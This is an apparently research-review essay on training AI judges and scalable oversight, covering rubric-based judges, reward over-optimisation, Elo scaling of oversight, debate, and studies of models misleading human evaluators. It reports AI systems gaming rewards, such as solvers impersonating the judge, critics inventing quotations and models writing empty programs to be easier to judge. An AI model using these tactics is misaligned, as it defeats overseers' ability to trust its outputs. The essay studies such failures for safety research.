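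| Source of the reward in the DynamicRubric study | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2.0 | WildBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.5 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 57.8 |
| 27B reward model | 50.6 | 15.3 | 22.3 | 60.2 |
| 70B reward model | 35.2 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.2 |
| Criteria by a 235B model that saw only the question | 58.5 | 15.7 | 25.2 | 61.6 |
| DynamicRubric, 8B | 67.1 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 64.3 |

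Training with the 70B model as the judge made the policy worse on two of the four benchmarks. The 27B model was less accurate than the 70B model on five of the six tests but trained a much better policy. A judge's accuracy on other models' responses is evidently a poor guide to its usefulness as a source of reward, which depends on whether it can tell apart the answers given by the policy being trained.

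The comparison with the 235B model is the most informative because both methods use weighted criteria. The larger model wrote its criteria from the question alone, while the smaller one had seen the answers and trained for the task. The table doesn't show how much each difference contributed. Seeing the answers isn't enough by itself, since the 70B reward model was less accurate on four tests and more accurate on only one when it saw the whole set.

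Language models scored all four benchmarks, and they may be biased towards answers that do well on explicit criteria. GPT-4.1, used as a second rater, also put DynamicRubric first on every benchmark, but it could have the same bias. Stronger evidence is that the trained policies also improved on maths, science and coding tasks with answers that a program can check, although they were trained on open-ended questions. Tencent also put a model trained with DynamicRubric into WeChat's search service, where people searched more and stayed longer than with the previous model. This suggests that users liked the answers, but it doesn't show that the answers were more accurate.

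The smaller judge doesn't necessarily use less compute than the 70B reward model, since it has to write and check new criteria for every set of answers. Training the policy with it took 3 times as many GPU-hours as training without a learned judge, compared with 2.4 times for the reward model.

### Updated and outdated judges

None of this shows that the judge has to keep learning after the first round. To test whether it does, the researchers ran one full round and then tried two versions of the next.

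The judge improved more when its training continued on answers from the improved policy than on answers from the original one, and more training on the original policy's answers sometimes made it worse. Continuing to train the policy with the updated judge produced larger gains on all four benchmarks than continuing with the first-round judge.

The updated judge had also had more training, so the comparison of policies doesn't fully separate the effect of being up to date from the effect of extra training. But the comparison of judges suggests that extra training on old answers would have helped little. The experiment covered only two rounds, so it can't show whether the judge would keep up over a long period of training.

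Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, found a larger effect in mathematics. Their method uses no correct answers at all. A single network solves the problems and checks the solutions, and what happens depends on how far its attempts agree:

- If at least 60% of the attempts reach the same answer, the method treats that answer as correct. It trains the network to solve the problem and to recognise the answer as right.
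- If the most common answer has less than 40% of the attempts, the network checks up to five leading answers eight times each. The method accepts the most common one that passes more than half of its checks, and skips the problem if none does.
- In between, the method accepts the most common answer without checking.

The middle group gets no checks because checking would not help. Where agreement was low, checking picked the right answer more often than majority vote did, by over 5 percentage points at best, but elsewhere the advantage almost disappeared. Checking has an advantage because it is easier than solving, since the network can substitute a proposed answer back into the problem and look for a contradiction. A judge has no comparably easy way to find out whether an agent is honest.

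Li and colleagues then stopped updating the checker while the solver continued to learn. The table shows a 4-billion-parameter model's results on AIME 2025, a set of difficult competition problems.

| Checker in Li and colleagues' study | Average accuracy of one attempt | Chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right |
|---|---|---|
| Updated with the solver | 18.2% | 47.0% |
| Frozen | 9.8% | 28.8% |

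The frozen checker's error rate rose above 35% as the solver's answers changed, while the updated checker's fell. Freezing the checker also reduced performance on the other four benchmarks in this comparison. But some of the difference may arise because the same network does both jobs, so training it to check answers may also make it better at finding them, even if the checks are no more useful.

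The method averaged 42.5% accuracy over all six benchmarks, closing most of the gap between an earlier method that relied on majority vote (32.7%) and ordinary training on the correct answers (45.6%). But agreement among a model's own attempts isn't anchor data, because it depends on the model. If most attempts make the same mistake, the method trains the solver to repeat it and the checker to approve it. Late in training, about 30% of the answers that the method treated as correct were wrong. A model can still improve at mathematics with that error rate, since mistakes there tend to scatter over many different answers, but attempts to judge an agent's honesty could easily all go wrong in the same direction.

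### When the judge and the judged share a reward

Singh and colleagues had a more reliable source of truth. Their model writes programs, and running each program on test cases shows whether it works. The model learns to write solutions and to compare pairs of them, using the solutions it has just written. For each solution in a pair, it gives a score v between 0 and 1. The truth y is 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. The solution contributes

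½(1 − |v − y|)

to the judging reward, but only if v is within 0.2 of y. A judge that gives a working program 0.9 and a broken one 0.3 earns 0.45 for the first and nothing for the second.

The condition is there because, without it, the model learned to give every solution a score of about 0.5. These scores were never badly wrong and always earned half of the reward, but they were useless. With the condition, a score of 0.5 earns nothing, so the model has to score solutions above or below 0.5 to earn any reward.

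Another failure is more worrying for training judges and judged agents together. When the model could earn judging rewards on pairs of broken programs, it was liable to start writing empty programs, which are very easy to judge. Because one network earned both rewards, it gained judging rewards by writing worse programs. Singh and colleagues prevented this by using only pairs with at least one working program. A judged agent with a stake in its judge's success may similarly become easy to judge instead of good. Separate networks with separate rewards would remove that incentive.

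Singh and colleagues tested whether the judge needs current answers by training another model on the same two tasks, but having it judge solutions that the original model wrote before training began. The model that judged its own current solutions did better on all three programming benchmarks. This agrees with the other two studies, and because the labels here came from running the programs, label errors can't explain the advantage.

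On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, the model wrote 16 solutions to each problem and chose one. It succeeded on 53.9% of problems when trained to compare pairs of solutions, and on 47.4% when trained to rate them singly. Learning to judge pairs also improved the model's first attempts by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points over ordinary training, even though ordinary training used eight solutions per problem and this method used four solutions and four judgements. The abstract of the conference version of *V1* also reports gains in mathematics and in areas without checkable answers.

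### Provers that mislead on purpose

In all these systems, wrong answers are failures. Earlier work trained a model to produce wrong answers that look right, which comes closer to the problem of deception. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI observed that training a model only to get the right answer can make its solutions harder to follow, and they wanted solutions that a weaker judge could check.

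Their method trains three kinds of model in turn on school-level maths problems. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a misleading prover is rewarded for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier then trains on solutions from both, including the most convincing mistakes the misleading prover has found so far. The misleading prover resembles an exploiter in AlphaStar's league.

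During training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. The researchers also gave people limited time to decide whether each solution was correct. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the misleading prover's, although the provers had trained only against the small verifier.

The same game taught one model to be clear and another to deceive people. The benefit depends on developers releasing only the helpful model, which they can do here because they wrote the two reward functions and know which model is which. A judge in the environments described earlier has to infer an agent's intent from its behaviour, but Kirchner's verifier isn't trained to do this. It judges only whether a solution is correct, so it treats an honest mistake the same as a deliberate one.

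DynamicRubric also has difficulty judging character, because all eight answers in a set come from the same policy. If the policy flatters its users in every answer, all eight will fail a criterion that checks for flattery, and the criterion will earn 0, just as it would if all eight passed. The splitting reward would therefore train the judge to stop checking for flattery. The same would happen with any other fault that appears in every answer, which could well include a settled dishonest motive.

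To train this kind of judge on character, designers would have to fill each set with behavior from agents that have different hidden types. They would also need anchors from situations where lying would have benefited the agent, labeled with each agent's true motives. Designers can write these labels themselves for scripted agents, but nobody yet has a reliable way to identify the motives a model has learned in training.

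## What happens when the judge falls behind

When an agent becomes more capable than its judge, the judge makes more mistakes, and the kind of mistake determines what the agent learns. If the judge can no longer tell cheats from honest agents, it accepts both equally often, and the payoff condition for honesty fails.

A judge can also do worse than chance. If it consistently prefers the more persuasive agent, and agents that cheat are more persuasive because they can say whatever sounds best, training favours them even more strongly.

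A judge that makes the same mistakes as the agent it judges is harder to spot, because a test of its overall accuracy doesn't show which answers it misjudges. Suppose an agent gets 20% of its answers wrong and its judge is 90% accurate. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, it accepts a tenth of the wrong answers, or 2% of all answers. If all its mistakes are on questions the agent also gets wrong, it accepts half of the wrong answers, or 10% of all answers.

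### Separate ratings for judging and evading

To predict how often a judge will catch a more capable agent, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, borrowed the Elo rating system from chess. They treat oversight as a game in which the agent tries to get past the judge. If the judge's rating is J and the agent's is A, the judge wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − J)/400)).

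The judge wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, and about 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind.

Engels and colleagues gave each language model one rating for judging and another for evading the judge, choosing the ratings that best fit the win rates between all pairs of models.

They then compared these role ratings with general ability, which they measured by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They describe the relation in three parts. Below a certain level of general ability, the role rating stays flat because the model can't do the job at all. Above that level, it rises linearly with general ability. Above a second, higher level, it stops rising because there is nothing left to gain, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

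The researchers first tried this on a counting game with a known winning strategy. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play the game. The programs' ratings showed all three parts, though some of the weaker models deviated from the line.

The slopes of the straight parts determine whether a judge catches up or falls further behind as all models improve. In an invented example, a judge is 300 rating points behind the agent and has a 15% chance of winning. Both models then gain 200 points of general ability. If judging has a slope of 1.5 and evading a slope of 1, the judge gains 300 rating points and the agent 200, so the deficit shrinks to 200 and the judge's chance rises to 24%. If the slopes are swapped, the deficit grows to 400 and the chance falls to 9%, although the difference in general ability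 hasn't changed.

### The slopes in Mafia and Debate

In the researchers' version of Mafia, five villagers play against one secret Mafia member, who eliminates a villager every night. Each day, the surviving players speak three times in random order and then vote on whom to eliminate. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia member, and the Mafia member wins by surviving until only one villager is left.

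Ratings in both roles rose roughly in a straight line with general ability, but more steeply for villagers. Greater general ability therefore helped models detect deception more than it helped them deceive, so a judge at a fixed general disadvantage should do better as models advance. The researchers tried only this arrangement and note that more Mafia members or villagers of mixed ability might change the slopes.

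In Debate, two models argue for three rounds before the judge picks a winner. The debaters' rating stayed flat as their general ability rose, while the judge's rating increased. The debaters' flat rating is good news because it means more capable debaters don't put the judge at a greater disadvantage. The pattern held on three sets of questions, but neither rating changed much on a fourth. Each set had only 20 questions.

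These experiments tested models that researchers had told to deceive, not models that had learned to deceive through training. Training could improve skill at deception separately from general ability. Sarkar's imposters, for example, learned to imitate crewmates' speech by playing against them. An agent that trains against a judge in this way could become much better at evading it without becoming more capable at anything else.

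### Oversight in stages

A judge too weak to oversee a model might still oversee a slightly weaker one, which could then oversee a stronger one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

Suppose that both slopes are 1 and that the strongest model is 400 points above the first judge in general ability. Let D be the role gap, which is the strongest model's rating for evading minus the first judge's rating for judging. With n equal stages, the judge's deficit at each stage is

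D − 400 + 400/n.

With two stages, for instance, the middle model is 200 general points from each end. It is rated 200 points lower at evading than the strongest model, so the first judge's deficit against it is D − 200. It is rated 200 points higher at judging than the first judge, so its own deficit against the strongest model is also D − 200. The table gives the results for two values of D. A negative deficit means that the judge is ahead.

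| Role gap D | Stages | Deficit at each stage | Chance at each stage | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 400 | 2 | 200 | 24.0% | 5.8% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0 | 2 | −200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 0 | 3 | −267 | 82.3% | 55.7% |

When D is 400, a judge and an agent of equal general ability would be evenly matched. Adding a stage makes each contest easier, but not enough to make up for having to win twice. When D is 0, a judge would be 400 points ahead of an equally able agent. Adding a second stage then helps, but adding a third does slightly more harm than good.

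The researchers prove that when both slopes are 1, a single stage is best if the role gap equals the general gap, and their calculations give the same answer if the role gap is larger. Staging therefore doesn't help when deceiving is as easy as judging, so designers first have to find a task that favours the judge.

Engels and colleagues used the slopes they measured and the best number of stages for each game to estimate success rates at a general gap of 400 points. The rates were 13.5% for Mafia, 51.7% for Debate, 10.0% for a game about finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI system. They fall further for larger gaps. Debate has the highest rate, but a judge that guesses will pick the right debater half the time, so at 51.7% the judge can hardly tell the debaters apart. In Mafia, by contrast, players who act at random almost never win.

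The percentages themselves deserve little weight. The fourteen models had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, a range of 274 points, so the estimates for a gap of 400 assume that the straight lines continue beyond the data. The experiments ended in April 2025, and the strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, which is far less capable than today's models. The calculation also treats the stages as independent, which they may not be if the models share weaknesses.

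Another assumption is that a model that loses the game can become the next judge. The villagers in Mafia win by exposing a liar, but exposing it doesn't make it fit to judge the next game. Developers would still need to make it honest, and the success rates don't include the chance that they fail.

### Optimising against a fixed judge

A judge can fall behind during training even if the agent's general ability stays the same, because training searches for whatever the judge scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this affects quality. Because people's judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, then optimised a language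 model against each one.

At first the true score and the small judge's score rose together. Later the true score began to fall while the small judge's score kept rising. This is over-optimisation, an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

The formulas use a distance d, which is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave originally. One way to optimise is to sample n answers and keep the one the judge scores highest. The gain in true score is then

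R = d(α − βd),

and with reinforcement learning it is

R = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β how quickly the judge's errors reduce that improvement. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the first formula, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2 and falls back to zero when d = 4. Optimising beyond that point makes the answers worse than they were without any optimisation. Gao and colleagues worked out the first formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

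Policies reached higher true scores when their judges were larger or had more training data. Judges of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion, and both reached their best true score at nearly the same distance. A bigger gap in size between judge and policy evidently doesn't always worsen over-optimisation, although the researchers compared only two policies, and neither had any incentive to deceive beyond the reward.

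Random errors in the judge's scores would not explain the fall. Suppose a score is the true quality plus unrelated noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Answers that score 2 points above the mean are then, on average, 1 point above the mean in true quality. Choosing higher-scoring answers still improves quality, only more slowly than the scores suggest. For the true score to fall, the judge's errors must be of another kind. For example, it might consistently overvalue a feature that becomes harmful when training pushes it to extremes.

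The problem persists without a separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train a model directly on preferences, and the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too. Models trained this way often exploit answer length, but correcting for it did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

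Gathering more data helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain from M comparisons when the policy may move no further than a KL divergence of K. The best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(min{log M, K}).

Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 1,000 to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by only about 41%. Moving the policy beyond the distance set by log M brings no more true gain and risks over-optimisation. The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter judge in place of people, smaller judges of up to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

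All those comparisons used answers the policy gave before training. A judge that receives correct labels for the policy's newest answers might do better than the limit suggests, which is one more reason to keep anchor data up to date.

### When the judges are people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training against an imperfect judge also produces answers that mislead people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train a model on people's preferences. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They gave people three minutes to check each answer, or ten minutes to check each program, and paid them more for being right.

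For the questions, one reward came from a judge trained on evaluations of similar answers, and another came from a general judge trained on Chatbot Arena preferences. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because the evaluators in a pilot study had relied on simple tests of their own. The table's first pair of columns covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

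| Task and source of reward in Wen and colleagues' study | Wrong answers people accepted: before, after | All answers people misjudged: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific judge | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, general judge | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

People approved of the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, though it was hardly more likely to be correct. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. People did barely better than guessing when they evaluated models trained with the general judge, and worse than guessing when they evaluated models trained with the task-specific judge.

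The evaluators used all the time they had for the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they weren't being lazy. The trained models had become better at inventing statistics, picking out quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer, and keeping an argument consistent. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

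In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the explanation. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, according to a check with GPT-4o. The judges that supplied the reward never saw the stories. When they repeated the original training, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Because the model had no way to find the right answer, it could earn reward only by arguing well for whichever answer it gave.

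The critics then repeated the training with the general judge, a newer model, and the full story for both model and judge. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was exploiting the judge. When they went back to the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the judge's score still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but not all of the difference between the two studies.

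Wen and colleagues defend their design by arguing that people with limited time can't check a long article either, so a judge without the story is a realistic stand-in. Their reply was published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. The critics didn't repeat the experiment with people or rerun the other two kinds of training. They also said they would be somewhat surprised if the shortened text explained most of the effect for programs.

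The dispute is mainly about how often ordinary training would produce this result. The people in the study did accept more wrong answers, but the conditions were unusually favourable to persuasion because the model couldn't find the right answer and the judge couldn't recognise it. When both could see the evidence, the model got more reward by being right. Designers of training environments can check for both problems in advance, at least for tasks where the judge can be shown all the evidence.

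### Agents that argue better than people

An agent that seeks its judge's approval is more likely to win it through persuasion alone than it was in 2024. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed British policy questions in writing with either an AI system or a person, who argued for one side. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion.

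The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and could win bonuses. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a conversation about something else, and the AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Debaters who then trained against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

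Much of the AI's advantage came from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

The total number of claims a persuader made predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. In the earlier test with padded product listings, language models also preferred the listing that claimed more. If agents were rewarded when the judge agreed with them, training would favour agents that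 make many claims, and inventing claims is easier than finding true ones.

The AI also had an advantage when real money was at stake. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated conversation, Claude raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

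These effects mostly wore off. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring for elections but not for training, because an agent only has to persuade its judge until the judge gives a score.

The AI systems in the study had instructions to persuade and did not learn from the participants' reactions. Most of the policy questions had no correct answer, so changing one's mind was not necessarily a mistake. The participants also had much less reason to be suspicious than a judge who expects liars. Still, the results make it risky to assume that a person can judge an agent reliably just by talking to it.

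### Judges that share the agent's mistakes

Designers could use a language model as the judge instead, since it can read long messages as quickly as another model writes them. But it may share the judged agent's mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a number that compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

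κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of two-option questions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, and they are both wrong on 5.5% of the questions instead of 1%. The full measure also accounts for how confident the models are and whether they choose the same wrong option.

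The researchers had nine models judge 39 models' answers to exam-style questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models similar to itself. More accurate models also tend to be more similar to a good judge, but the link between similarity and marks remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

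A judge from a different developer offers less protection than one might hope. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. These are correlations on multiple-choice tests, so they don't prove that similarity causes lenient judging. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the tests covered knowledge and reasoning, so they didn't measure whether models also miss the same signs of dishonesty.

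A copy of the judged agent is as capable as the agent but shares its blind spots. A weaker judge from another model family may catch errors that the copy would miss, but it may also overlook some that the copy would find.

Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If two judges each accept 10% of wrong answers, both will accept 1% of them if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if their mistakes are the same. Testing each judge separately would give the same error rate in either case, so developers have to compare which answers the judges get wrong, not just how many.

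## Detecting a capability gap and helping a weaker judge

A judge can miss most cheats and still have high accuracy if cheats are rare. Suppose it assesses 1,000 agents, 20 of which are cheats. It catches 5 of the cheats and wrongly accuses 10 of the 980 honest agents, so 975 of its verdicts are right, an accuracy of 97.5%. A judge that trusted every agent would score 98%.

Designers should therefore measure missed cheats and false accusations separately. This judge misses 75% of the cheats and accuses about 1% of the honest agents. If it partners with every agent it trusts, it chooses cheats with probability f = 0.75 and honest agents with probability h = 0.99. In the earlier example, a partnership is worth 10 and cheating adds 5, so a cheat's expected payoff is 0.75 × 15 = 11.25 and an honest agent's is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. Training would push agents towards cheating, and the judge's accuracy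 would fall noticeably only after many agents had switched.

Some researchers combine both kinds of mistake in one number, the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth, and this judge scores only 0.28. A low value is a useful sign that the verdicts are unreliable, but it doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes.

### Planting agents of known type

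To measure the two rates, designers need agents whose type they know. They can script some honest agents and some cheats, or train them in advance and freeze their networks, then mix them in with the judge's usual partners. Planting more cheats than the judge would normally meet makes the results more precise. A measured miss rate of 75% is uncertain by about 19 percentage points either way with 20 cheats, and by about 6 with 200. But a judge that notices a sudden rise in cheating may become warier, so planting the cheats a few at a time is safer.

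The planted agents have to stop learning, or their type may change. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to give wrong answers to maths problems while training it to convince a judge. The model eventually ignored the instruction and solved the problems, probably because it could win more easily with right answers.

Some of the planted cheating should also be on tasks the judge finds hard. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports that judges overlook cheating on science problems beyond their ability, so most of their remaining errors are misses. Agents scripted to cheat probably do it more crudely than agents that have learned from the judge's mistakes, so the real miss rate may be higher than the measured one.

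Designers can plot the judge's rates of misses and false accusations against the capability gap, using agents that range from weaker to much stronger than the judge. If misses rise with the gap while false accusations stay level, the stronger agents are escaping detection. If misses fall while false accusations rise, the judge may only have become more suspicious of everyone.

A judge's own skill may predict how badly it is fooled better than the capability gap does. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school maths against frozen judges, in twelve pairings. The judges saw the solutions but not the correct answers. How badly a judge was fooled correlated more closely with its initial skill at separating right from wrong solutions (−0.69) than with its lead over the model it judged (−0.30). Twelve pairings are too few to establish which matters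 more, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged. Still, the result is a good reason to plot error rates against the judge's own skill as well as against the gap.

Wang's experiment also shows why designers need tests that neither side trains on. In one pairing, the judge's scores alone would have suggested steady progress, because the share of solutions to held-out problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%. But the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

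### Debate

A judge that can't find an agent's mistakes may still recognise them when another capable agent points them out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses this idea in a game where two agents state their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent wins and the other loses, and both learn by self-play.

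In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the point on which the debate ends, and doesn't have to raise the passport problem or compare every possible destination. The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument, and each agent has an incentive to choose the line that hurts its opponent most.

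A mathematical example shows why an honest debater could win. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and the judge can test only one number for primality. Alice must also state how many of the primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 30 divisions, only one number is left, and the judge can test it. If Alice's total was right, Bob has no winning reply.

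Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge limited to polynomial time, where work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, can check one agent's solutions to problems in the class NP. If two agents debate optimally, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and is probably much larger. They treat this as an analogy, because real models don't play optimally and people are not algorithms.

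Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. This holds in the primes example, where every false total leads to a false claim that the judge can check. It may not hold when a flaw takes longer to explain than the judge is willing to listen. Debate is also useless when nobody can produce the evidence. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss when neither debater can show the coin, and evidence of an agent's motives is often just as hard to produce.

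"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which agents competed to convince an image classifier by revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't falsify them, which made lying harder than it is in conversation.

Two studies from 2024 tested debate with language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave debaters a text that the judge could not see. Debate helped weaker judges, and helped more when the researchers selected for persuasive debaters. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* extended the tests to mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage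 over hearing a single advocate and didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the benefit in the first study may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps if nothing is hidden. A strong model solved programming and logic problems and defended its solution, and in some runs a critic agreed or disagreed with it. In three of five model pairings, the critic improved the weaker judge's overall score by 7 to 16 points. The judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected hardly any more of the right ones.

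In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objection without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but designers can test for both conditions before adding a critic. One critique per answer may be enough, because further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

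Debate has helped human judges too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar technologies. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single advocate didn't help. Among language models, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

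Rhetoric can sway people who judge debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), tricks such as jargon and padding moved the verdicts of 369 participants 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one language model, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

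### When the debaters learn

Those experiments used debaters that weren't learning from the verdicts. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to play both solver and critic, with a weaker, frozen model as the judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six accepted the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as at the start. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers.

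A gain of two percentage points is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak. This stability is more useful in practice, because developers without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training. The critic had to keep learning as well. In preliminary runs with a frozen critic, debate did no better than the judge alone.

Training with debate takes longer, partly because the solver trains on only half of each batch. It fails when the critic finds it easier to fool the judge than to find real mistakes. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. A 150-word limit stopped this, but it also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic learned to invent quotations, and the judge believed them. Letting the solver reply offset much of the damage. Kenton and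 colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which solvers became more accurate while critics misled the judge with spurious objections.

Debate assesses claims and gives a judge only indirect evidence of the debaters' character. One version of the critic was told to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to nitpick just as a critic told to attack did, because both earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The solver told to mislead ended up giving right answers for a similar reason. A dishonest agent will tell the truth in a debate whenever doing so wins. Agents could debate whether another agent had lied, but they would need evidence that the judge could check, such as a record of what the accused agent knew at the time.

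### Asking people for labels

If no available critic is better than the judge, designers can ask people for help with the cases that are hardest for the judge. *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriFine, a system that decides when to ask. VeriFine trains a driving model that explains what it sees and chooses an action. The judge scores each answer on five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the action is safe and whether the explanation matches the camera images.

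Every 150 training steps, VeriFine tests the model on 2,134 fixed scenarios. A separate evaluator, which never supplies VeriFine's reward, compares the model's explanations with ones that experts have verified. Let ΔP be the change in this evaluator's score since the last test, and ΔR the change in the judge's score. VeriFine averages the last four values of ΔP to see whether progress has stalled. It also calculates

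G = |ΔR − ΔP|.

If the judge's score rises by 4 points and the evaluator's by 1, G is 3. A large G means the judge's reward no longer tracks performance, though it doesn't show whether the judge is too generous or too harsh.

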